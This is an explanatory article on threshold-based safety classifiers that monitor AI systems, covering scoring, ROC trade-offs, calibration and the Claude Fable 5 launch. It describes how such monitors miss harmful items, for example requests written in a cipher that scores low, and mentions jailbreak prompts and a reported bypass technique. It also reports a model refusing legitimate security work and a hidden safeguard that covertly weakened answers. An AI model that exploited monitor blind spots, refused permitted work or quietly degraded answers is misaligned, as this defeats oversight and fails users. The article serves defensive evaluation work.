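# Guardian-style safety monitors for AI systems: what a filter with one threshold can and cannot guarantee

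## How does a guardian filter decide what to block?

A guardian filter is a program that checks the text passing in both directions between an AI system and its users. Developers also call it a guard model, guardrail or safety classifier. A scoring model, usually a machine-learning classifier, gives each item of text a score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. A rule then blocks every item that scores at or above a fixed number, the threshold, and lets the rest through.

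The AI system behind the filter is usually a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and the filter adds a check that an operator can install, retune or replace without changing the model. Companies that rent a model over the internet cannot change it, so, as Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Context Injection*, they have to intervene while the system is running.

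### From comment moderation to guard models

The earliest filters of this kind came from online comment moderation. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, returned probabilities that a comment was toxic, insulting or threatening, and OpenAI and Microsoft offered similar services with their own categories. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta judged these tools a poor fit for chatbots because each enforced one fixed policy, ran on a small model and did not distinguish user prompts from assistant replies. They instead trained a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on labelled prompts and replies and released the result for anyone to download. Meta released a second and a third Llama Guard in 2024, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), and other groups released WildGuard and Aegis-Guard the same year. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 dates from October 2024, according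 to NVIDIA's catalogue page *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*. Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the Qwen3Guard family from Alibaba's Qwen team came next; *OwlSight* (2026) dates the first two to 2025.

Several newer guards appeared in 2026. IBM released version 4.1 of Granite Guardian in April (*Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*), and *Shieldstral* (2026) introduced a guard with only 3 billion parameters. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compared a new guard with most of the open guards then in use. Among those, the newest from Meta was still Llama Guard 4. Large developers also run filters that outsiders cannot download, such as the safety classifiers on Anthropic's Claude models.

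### Where the filter sits

An input filter scores the prompt before the main model answers. If it blocks the prompt, the user sees no harmful text, but the filter can judge only the request. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity, where the reply drifts after several paragraphs into instructions for making the poison. The main model may also be working from web pages, documents and the output of other programs, which the user didn't write and which may contain planted instructions.

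An output filter scores the model's reply rather than the user's request. These tasks differ because a harmful request can get a safe answer, such as a refusal or an account of how investigators study arson, and an innocent request can get a harmful one. Inan and colleagues illustrate their guard, Llama Guard, with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant who suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard uses the same model for both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes, to specify whose messages to classify.

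Most chat products show the reply while the model is still writing it, so an output filter that waits for the last word makes its decision after the user has read the text. The operator could hold the reply back until it is complete, but then every user would have to wait. The alternative is a streaming filter, which updates its score as each token arrives and so has to score an incomplete reply. For example, a reply that begins by naming the first thing one needs to synthesise a compound may turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe, and the opening words are not enough to determine which.

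A filter can also score the prompt and reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that scores the prompt first and then each new part of the reply in the context of the prompt, because some replies look harmless until the reader knows the question.

A filter that receives both the prompt and the reply may still judge only the prompt, so an output filter can behave much like a second input filter unless it is trained to avoid this. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with matched pairs, in which the same prompt had a safe reply and a harmful reply, so that only the reply could tell them apart. A guard they had trained on ordinary data handled just 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it was judging the prompt. In that data, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could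 do well in training without learning to judge the reply. To correct this, Lenin and colleagues trained it further on 106,043 replies, in which about half of the unsafe ones turn harmful partway through.

### What follows a block

When a filter blocks a prompt, the simplest outcome is a refusal. Xu and colleagues describe a filter that sits in front of the main model and returns a fixed refusal text for blocked prompts. It forwards all other prompts to the main model with a short safety report attached as a warning.

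In Anthropic's system, a block can affect later messages and billing as well as the current reply. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block before any output produces an empty reply with a refusal marker and, usually, the policy area concerned. A block partway through cuts the reply off, and Anthropic advises developers to discard the fragment. Developers can also have the system send the request to another Claude model, either one that Anthropic recommends for that policy area or one from their own list. Later messages in the conversation then generally go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Anthropic charges for refusals before output only in areas where it measures few false alarms, such as biology, and not in cybersecurity.

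According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the Claude app also switches flagged conversations to a less capable model by default. If the user turns automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model manually. Lenin and colleagues mention two gentler options, in which the application replaces the rest of the reply with something safe or lets it finish and sends it to a reviewer. These options don't change how the filter computes a score, but they do change how much a mistake hurts the user, since a harmless user who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets nothing.

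### From raw values to a score

Llama Guard is a convenient example of where a filter's score comes from. The operator gives the guard a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction about which party to judge, and a required output format. The output must begin with the word "safe" or "unsafe".

A language model does not pick a word outright. It first computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token it could produce next, and a larger value makes the token more likely. Inan and colleagues take the probability of the first token as their score. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out a version of the calculation that uses only the two words that matter. If *u* is the raw value for "unsafe" and *s* the raw value for "safe", the score is

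*p* = e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*s*)

Suppose that for some prompt *u* is 1.2 and *s* is 0.4. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.4 is about 1.49, so *p* is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or about 0.69. The weight the model gave to other words does not affect *p*, because the formula divides by the total for these two words alone.

The filter blocks a prompt if *p* is at or above the threshold. Wang and Li offer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as low, medium and high settings, with the low threshold being the strictest. The prompt with a score of 0.69 is blocked at 0.3 and 0.5 but passes at 0.7. A common default is 0.5. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a common interface for many guards, lists it for *HarmAug-Guard*, a small classifier with 435 million parameters, and advises users to lower it to catch borderline content or raise it to reduce false alarms. Its only significance is that the guard gives the two words equal weight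 at that point. Anthropic deliberately puts the boundary elsewhere in at least one case. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* depicts a single dividing line with a safety margin of very probably benign material on the blocked side.

Engineers often work with the raw values directly, which doesn't change what the filter blocks. The odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal e^(*u* − *s*), so the log-odds are *u* − *s*, or 0.8 in the example. A probability threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a log-odds threshold of log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, so the example falls below the threshold on both scales, with a probability of 0.69 and log-odds of 0.8. A probability threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero. Because the log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, an item is always on the same side of the threshold on both scales.

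The same holds for any other rescaling that keeps the order of the scores, provided that the operator rescales the threshold too. Doubling every log-odds value would raise the example's score from 0.69 to 0.83 and the threshold from 0.7 to 0.84, so the prompt would still pass. A fixed-threshold filter's decisions therefore depend only on how it ranks items and where the threshold falls in that ranking. The formula alone does not justify reading a score of 0.69 as meaning that 69 in 100 such prompts are harmful.

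### Several scores, one decision

Many filters give an item one score for each category of harm. To compare such tools with Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used each item's highest category score as its overall score. For example, an item that scores 0.2 for violence and 0.6 for self-harm gets 0.6 overall. A threshold on the overall score therefore blocks an item exactly when at least one of its category scores reaches the threshold.

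A streaming filter scores a reply at every token. If it applies a threshold to each token, it blocks the reply as soon as any token's score reaches the threshold, so longer replies have more chances to be blocked. If each token of a harmless reply had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, a 500-token reply would have a nearly 5% chance of being cut off. Token scores in real text are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but the problem is real enough that designers avoid blocking a reply because of a single moderate spike in the score.

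Lenin and colleagues' HaloGuard 2.0 stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70. With the scores 0.10, 0.82, 0.40, 0.74 and 0.71, the isolated 0.82 has no effect and the filter stops the reply at the fifth token. Requiring a longer run would suppress more false alarms, but it would miss harmful answers that are only a few tokens long. Lenin and colleagues point out that such answers are so rare in most test sets that the average results would hardly show the misses.

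This rule uses two cutoffs, but it is equivalent to one score with one threshold. The combined score is the largest value in the whole reply after dividing each token's score by 0.975 and the lower score of each neighbouring pair by 0.70. The filter blocks the reply when the combined score is at least 1, so anything provable about a single fixed threshold also applies to this rule.

### Scores from inside the main model

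The guards described so far are separate models that process the text again. Another design needs less computation because it uses numbers the main model has already produced. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These carry information about what the text means. A linear probe, the simplest classifier that uses them, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and turns the sum *x* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). A sum of 0.8 gives 0.69, the same result as before, because *x* is the log-odds.

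Alibaba's AAIG group describes a more elaborate version in *PGuard* (2026). Its classifier combines activations from several layers, in proportions that can change from token to token, and some variants also keep a running summary of the earlier part of the reply. The classifier gives a probability for each category of harm, and each category has its own threshold. When a reply reaches a threshold, the application can report, interrupt or steer it. Because the main model has already done most of the computing, the monitor added an overhead of only 0.82% to 2.26% to running a model with 122 billion parameters. On text prompts, its detection results were close to but below those of Qwen3Guard, a separate guard.

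Such a classifier needs access to the main model's internals, so a company that only rents the model can't use one. Developers with their own models have adopted the method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added these classifiers, called probes, to the version of Gemini that customers use.

### Guards that print only a verdict

Some guards don't give the operator a score. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* component, which runs version 3 of Meta's guard, searches the printed output for the word "unsafe" and leaves the score empty. There is still a threshold, because a model that always prints its most likely word prints "unsafe" when the raw value for that word is higher than the one for "safe", which happens when *p* is above 0.5. But the operator cannot change this threshold or tell an item at 0.51 from one at 0.99.

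Generative Qwen3Guard, the variant that writes out its judgement as text, labels each item "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The operator can choose only between a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The team also found that the built-in boundary depends on the training data. When they doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in an evenly balanced set, the guard became more permissive and relabelled some borderline items as safe. An operator who wants a different boundary would have to retrain the guard.

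Wang and Li, whose own product competes with Qwen3Guard, claim that Qwen3Guard cannot have an adjustable threshold because its output opens with a fixed heading, so the first token carries no verdict. This seems too strong. The verdict word comes a little later, and the model computes raw values there too. Because Qwen3Guard's weights are public, an operator who runs the model could take a score at that position, but would have to test whether the score ranks borderline items well.

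IBM tells developers to use Granite Guardian strictly for yes-or-no judgements, with or without written reasoning beforehand. But its page *What is Granite Guardian?* describes a risk score in three bands: 0 to 0.3 for low risk, 0.4 to 0.7 for material that someone should review, and 0.8 to 1.0 for material to flag or restrict, which leaves a score such as 0.35 outside every band. Such differences make guards awkward to compare, and *OwlSight* had to set rules for converting each guard's native output into a common label before testing four of them side by side.

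### The four outcomes

Suppose an invented filter blocks every item that scores 2 or higher. Its scores for harmless items follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0, and its scores for harmful items follow one with a mean of 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores are not probabilities and do not need to be, since only their order matters. Someone then runs 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, all reliably labelled, through the filter. About 500 harmful items pass, because the threshold is at the mean of the harmful scores. The filter also blocks about 23 harmless items, because the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean of the harmless scores and about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

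| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless items | 23 (false positives) | 977 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, here 23 out of 1,000, or 2.3%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful items that it blocks, here 50%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that pass. It always equals one minus the detection rate, so here it is also 50%.

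Each of these rates is a share of the total in its own row of the table. The false positive rate of 2.3% is the share of harmless items that the filter blocked. The share of blocked items that were harmless is a different figure, which in this test was 23 of 523, or 4.4%. That share would change with the mix of harmful and harmless items, even if the filter and its threshold stayed the same. The filter's operating point on these data is the pair of its false positive rate and detection rate, here 2.3% and 50%.

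## What is gained and lost by moving the threshold?

The invented filter above, with its threshold at 2, blocks 2.3% of harmless items and 50% of harmful ones. An operator who thinks it misses too much can lower the threshold. The filter then blocks everything it blocked before, plus the items that score between the new threshold and the old one. Some of those items are harmful and some are harmless, so lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and raising it lowers both.

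A table of the normal distribution is enough to compute this filter's rates. The false positive rate at a threshold *t* is the share of a standard normal distribution above *t*. Harmful scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2, so the detection rate is the share of the standard normal distribution above *t* − 2.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
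| 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 36% |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

As the threshold rises, the filter misses more harmful items for each additional harmless item it lets through. Raising the threshold from 1.00 to 1.645 lets through about 11 more of every 100 harmless items and about 20 more of every 100 harmful ones. Raising it from 2.326 to 3.09 lets through less than 1 more of every 100 harmless items and 23 more of every 100 harmful ones. An operator might still want the higher setting, because a service with a million harmless exchanges a day would block 10,000 of them at a false positive rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

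In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that any attempt to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through must make the system less useful or harder to use. They work at Enkrypt AI, which has a guardrail product. For a threshold on a fixed score, this trade-off follows from the definition. As a claim about all filters it is too strong, because a better scoring model can improve the detection rate and the false positive rate at once. If retraining raised the average harmful score in the example from 2 to 3 and changed nothing else, the detection rate at 1% false positives would rise from 37% to 75%.

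### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-offs available across all thresholds. Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis.

With a very high threshold the filter blocks nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the running example's curve climbs almost straight up, reaching 14% detection at 0.1% false positives and 37% at 1%. It then starts to bend, passes through 64% at 5% and 84% at 16%, and runs nearly flat to the top right corner, where the filter blocks everything. Random scores would give a straight diagonal between the two corners.

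The slope of the curve is the increase in the detection rate per unit increase in the false positive rate. For this example it equals e^(2*t* − 2), which is about 65 at a threshold of 3.09, 7.4 at a threshold of 2 and exactly 1 at a threshold of 1. So at a threshold of 2, an operator who accepts one more false positive per 1,000 harmless items catches about seven more per 1,000 harmful ones. Below a threshold of 1, each additional percentage point of detection adds more than one percentage point of false positives.

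The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the graph in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the running example, the harmful item's score minus the harmless item's score follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation √2 (about 1.41), so it is positive 92% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.92, on a scale where random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

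The AUROC depends only on the scoring model and the data, so it is 0.92 in every row of the table above, whether the filter misses 16% of harmful items or 86%. It also gives as much weight to false positive rates of 60% or 70%, which no operator would accept, as to rates near zero. Suppose a second filter has the same harmless scores, but its harmful scores average 3.16 and have twice the standard deviation. Its AUROC is also 0.92, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it detects 51% of harmful items, against 14% for the running example. Anyone choosing between the two for a busy service would need to compare their detection rates at the false positive rate they plan to use.

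### Measuring the trade on a real guard

An evaluator can draw the curve for a real guard by scoring a labelled set of items once, keeping the scores and moving the threshold across them. Every threshold then applies to the same texts and scores, so a lower one can never block fewer items than a higher one.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, December 2025) reports a small experiment with a harmfulness classifier placed behind Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The experiment compared thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 with no filter, using 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts (written to get around a model's safety training) and 50 harmless prompts. The project's labels are "mild" for 0.5 and "strict" for 0.8, but the 0.8 filter is more permissive because it blocks only scores of 0.8 and above.

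Without any added safety instructions, 48% of malware requests ended in a harmful result with no filter, 44% with a threshold of 0.5, and 38% with a threshold of 0.8. If both thresholds had been applied to the same replies, the higher one could not have led to fewer harmful results. But the language model wrote new replies for each setting, with some randomness, and the gap between 44% and 38% is three prompts out of 50, so the drop may be due to chance.

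The classifier used to filter replies also scored the final results, a weakness that Abdulkadir acknowledges. At the 0.5 setting, the filter replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or higher with a refusal, yet the classifier still labelled 44% of the exchanges as harmful. Unless the final scoring used a lower cutoff, the classifier was probably reacting to the prompts, which is the failure that Lenin and colleagues found in their own guard. The experiment therefore doesn't give a usable detection rate or false positive rate for either threshold.

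### When one threshold is the best possible rule

Instead of using a threshold, a filter could block, for example, everything that scores between 1 and 2, or everything with a very low or very high score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the best rule.

The lemma uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how common that score is among harmful items divided by how common it is among harmless ones. According to the lemma, the rule with the highest detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, say 1%, blocks scores in descending order of likelihood ratio until it has blocked 1% of harmless items.

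The proof compares the best rule with any rival that has the same false positive rate or a lower one. Scores that only the rival blocks have likelihood ratios below the cutoff, and scores that only the best rule blocks have ratios at or above it. Because the rival's false positive rate is no higher, it blocks no more harmless items in the first group than it lets through in the second. The first group also has fewer harmful items per harmless item, so the rival cannot catch more harmful items than the best rule does.

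In the running example, the likelihood ratio of a score *t* is e^(2*t* − 2), which is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. The ratio increases with *t*, so the highest scores have the highest ratios and the best rule is a single threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, this rule detects 37% of harmful items, and no other rule based on the score alone can detect more. A rule that extracted more information from the text could detect more, because the lemma applies only to rules that use the same evidence.

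A single threshold is not the best rule when a higher score doesn't always mean higher odds of harm. Suppose some harmful requests are written in a cipher the scoring model can't read, and the model gives such text unusually low scores. A test with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful items might then give the following results.

| Score | Harmless items | Harmful items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
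| Very low | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Low | 790 | 100 | 0.13 |
| Middle | 150 | 200 | 1.3 |
| High | 50 | 500 | 10 |

A filter that blocks items with very low or high scores blocks 700 harmful items and 60 harmless ones, which is 70% detection at a 6% false positive rate. A single threshold with the same false positive rate blocks the high scores and a thin slice of the middle ones, so it catches about 513 harmful items, or 51%.

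The ROC curve of a single threshold shows the problem. Here, detection rises only from 70% to 80% as the false positive rate rises from 20% to 99%, and then jumps to 100% when everything is flagged. A good curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points, because an operator could reach any point on that line by choosing randomly between the two thresholds for each item. But in a small test, a slight dip below the line may be due to chance.

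The other common failure arises when several kinds of harm share one score, as they do when a filter keeps only an item's highest category score. Suppose that a filter covers cybersecurity and biology, and that lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 in a test blocks another 80 harmless and 40 harmful items about cybersecurity, and another 10 harmless and 60 harmful items about biology. Lowering the threshold for biology alone would block 60 of the 100 additional harmful items but only 10 of the 90 additional harmless ones. A filter that uses only the shared score cannot do that. The lemma also counts every missed item equally, although an operator may care far more about a missed weapons recipe than a missed insult.

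### Choosing a threshold from a false positive budget

Even where a threshold is the best kind of rule, the lemma does not determine which threshold to use. Many operators start with the false positive rate they can tolerate. They score a set of harmless items and place the threshold so that the tolerated share scores at or above it. With 10,000 harmless items and a tolerated rate of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score, which is the 99th percentile of the harmless scores. In the running example, the threshold is 2.326 for a rate of 1%, 1.645 for 5% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

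This method needs no harmful examples, which are harder to collect and label, but without them it can't measure how many harmful items the filter misses. The running example and the retrained version with a harmful average of 3 have identical harmless scores, so a 1% budget puts both thresholds at 2.326. At that threshold, the running example detects 37% of harmful items and the retrained version detects 75%.

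An operator can instead use the scores of harmful items to set the threshold for a chosen miss rate. In the running example, missing only 5% of harmful items requires a threshold of 0.355, which blocks 36% of harmless items. Missing only 1% requires blocking 63% of harmless items.

A service can also stay within its overall false positive budget while blocking some users far more often than others. If 2% of harmless exchanges are about computer security, and the filter blocks 40% of those and 0.2% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is still 1%, but security workers would find the service close to unusable.

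### Choosing a threshold from costs

The alternative is to compare how bad the two kinds of mistake are. Suppose that missing a harmful item is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If an item has a probability *p* of being harmful, the expected loss is 1,000 × *p* from letting it through and 1 − *p* from blocking it. Blocking is better once the odds of harm, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed 1 to 1,000.

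Before the filter scores an item, the odds that the item is harmful are about 1 to 10,000. The score multiplies those odds by the score's likelihood ratio, so the odds reach 1 to 1,000 when the ratio is 10. In the running example, the ratio at a score of *t* is e^(2*t* − 2), which equals 10 when *t* = 1 + ln(10) / 2, or about 2.15. At this threshold the filter blocks 1.6% of harmless items and 44% of harmful ones.

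The next table gives the losses for a million items, 100 of which are harmful. One unit is the loss from blocking one harmless item.

| Threshold | Harmless items blocked | Harmful items missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1.00 | 158,600 | 16 | 174,500 |
| 1.645 | 50,000 | 36 | 86,100 |
| 2.15 | 15,800 | 56 | 71,700 |
| 2.326 | 10,000 | 63 | 72,800 |
| 3.09 | 1,000 | 86 | 87,200 |

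The threshold of 1.00 catches more harmful items than the other thresholds, but it is still worse than having no filter because harmless items are so numerous that it wrongly flags too many of them. Thresholds of 2.15 and 2.326 perform nearly the same, so a small error in placing the threshold matters little if the assumptions are right.

The assumptions matter more, because each tenfold change in the odds of harm, or in how bad a miss is relative to a false block, moves the best threshold by 1.15. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold would fall to 1.00 and the filter would detect 84% of harmful items. If it were only 100 times as bad, the threshold would rise to about 3.30 and the filter would detect about 10%. People can easily disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a miss is, and any weighting has to come from someone's judgement. For example, when searching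 for good settings, Abdulkadir gave the malware rate and the jailbreak rate four times the weight of the rate on harmless prompts, and describes the weights as hand-picked.

A gentler response to a block, such as an answer from a weaker model, makes false blocks less harmful and so also justifies a lower threshold. Making a false block a tenth as harmful has the same effect on the choice of threshold as making a miss ten times as harmful.

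### Reading a score as a probability

The calculation above required the exact distribution of scores, which the example supplied. An operator with a real guard has only the score, and would like to treat it as the probability *p*. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, as assumed above, the operator would then block any item with a score of at least 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The usual default of 0.5 would be right only if a miss and a false block were equally bad.

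This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that nine in ten items scoring 0.9 are harmful. Calibration depends on the mix of items. The earlier prompt that scored 0.69 had odds of 2.2 to 1 of being harmful. If those odds are right for a test set that is half harmful, they shrink to about 2.2 to 10,000 in traffic where 1 item in 10,000 is harmful.

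Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured how far nine guards departed from calibration on 12 public datasets. They used the expected calibration error. A guard's confidence is the probability it gives to whichever verdict it chose, so a harm score of 0.1 is a verdict of "safe" with a confidence of 0.9. The method sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

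ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, and 80% of them are correct. It gives another 200 with an average confidence of 70%, and 65% of those are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5, or 13 percentage points.

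Liu and colleagues regard a calibration error above 10% as poor, and every guard's average exceeded that. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. The first Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts, ranging from 9.0% on one dataset to 68.1% on another. The guards tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%, but were wrong more often than that confidence implies.

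A guard can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of blocked items that are harmful, but its calibration error was 34.9%. These measurements are of guards from 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for newer ones.

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the scores without retraining. One repair, temperature scaling, divides the raw values by a constant. With a constant of 2, the earlier prompt's log-odds of 0.8 become 0.4 and its score falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Temperature scaling reduced the average error on replies for eight of the nine guards, but Llama Guard's fell only from 22.7% to 19.4%. Another repair, contextual calibration, gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and corrects for whichever verdict the guard leans towards. It helped five of the six guards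 on prompts but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%. No repair brought any guard's average below 10%.

Both repairs keep the order of the scores, so they don't change the ROC curve or the AUROC. An operator who sets the threshold from a false positive budget therefore gains nothing from them.

An operator who sets the threshold by weighing how bad misses and false positives are may need more than a low calibration error. For example, a guard might give a score of 0.001 to items of which 1% are harmful. The gap is less than one percentage point, so it hardly affects the calibration error, but the odds of harm are ten times what the operator believes. In the running example, that is enough to misplace the threshold by 1.15. When harm is rare and misses are serious, the decision depends on scores near zero, and the standard calibration error is too coarse to check them. Until someone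 has tested the guard in that range, a false positive budget is the safer starting point.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose to accept many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

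According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made its safety margin, the band of probably benign requests that it blocks on purpose, much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. This is consistent with weighing the harm of misses against that of false blocks, since even a small probability of harm justifies a block if a miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic did not quantify these harms, but it argued that a false block was less harmful than usual because an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal", as its launch announcement put it.

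According to the same announcement, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the classifiers were right to trigger, so it is not a false positive rate. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 harmless exchanges, and each exchange independently had a 0.25% chance of triggering the classifiers, about 5% of sessions would contain a false alarm.

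The average also combined very different groups of users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could expect to trigger the safeguards constantly. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had triggered them just by using standard oncology terms. Independent testers also had trouble. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the share of test prompts that Fable 5 did not answer itself varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

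*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) gives some idea of how unevenly such mistakes fall, although it measured refusals by a language model itself, with no separate filter. Campbell analysed 2,390 interactions from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the model refused 12.2% of them. It refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Stating that the work was authorised did not help. When Campbell removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A filter that relied on the same vocabulary would give high scores to the same harmless people, and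 no threshold would separate them from attackers.

Some of the anger over Fable 5 was about a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models without telling users. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so hiding a safeguard deprives the operator of evidence about its errors.

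Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model from 12 June until 1 July. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

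Anthropic then tried to reduce false positives by rewriting the rules that define forbidden content, with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retraining the classifier on new data. On 7 August it announced that the updated classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better ROC curve and how much from moving along the old one. The August announcement applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from 1 September, applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

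The September release brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the expected drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not write code that exploits them. Some requests that were correctly blocked under the old policy now count as harmless, so the drop doesn't show that the safeguards became more accurate. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic still describes a "wider safety margin", adopted because the model is more capable in cybersecurity. The safeguards produce fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

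## What does a stated accuracy say about a filter?

Developers often summarise a filter in one figure, its accuracy, which is the share of all items that it handles correctly. A correct decision is either a harmful item blocked or a harmless item let through, so accuracy combines the detection rate *D* with the false positive rate *F*. If *b* is the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, then

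accuracy = *b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *F*)

The two rates describe how the filter performs on each kind of item. The weights *b* and 1 − *b* depend only on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set. Test sets are often close to half harmful, while the traffic in the earlier cost example had one harmful item in 10,000.

With its threshold at 2.326, the invented filter detects 37% of harmful items and blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful, it catches 37 harmful exchanges, misses 63, and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 99.0%, but a filter that blocks nothing is wrong only about the 100 harmful exchanges, so its accuracy is 99.99%. On a test set that is half harmful, the invented filter's accuracy at the same threshold is 68%, and the accuracy of the filter that blocks nothing is 50%.

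An operator who chose the threshold with the highest accuracy would also get different thresholds from the two sets, 1.00 from the half-harmful set and about 5.6 from the million exchanges. At 5.6, the filter catches fewer than 1 in 6,000 harmful items. Accuracy gives equal weight to a miss and a false block, so when harmless items are this common, the filter makes the fewest mistakes by blocking almost nothing.

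### Base rates and precision

Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful. In the million exchanges, the invented filter blocks 10,036 items and 37 of them are harmful, so its precision is 0.37%. On the half-harmful test set, its precision is 97%. The odds that a blocked item is harmful are

*b* / (1 − *b*) × *D* / *F*

At this threshold, *D* / *F* is about 37, so the odds that an item is harmful rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 270 once the filter blocks it.

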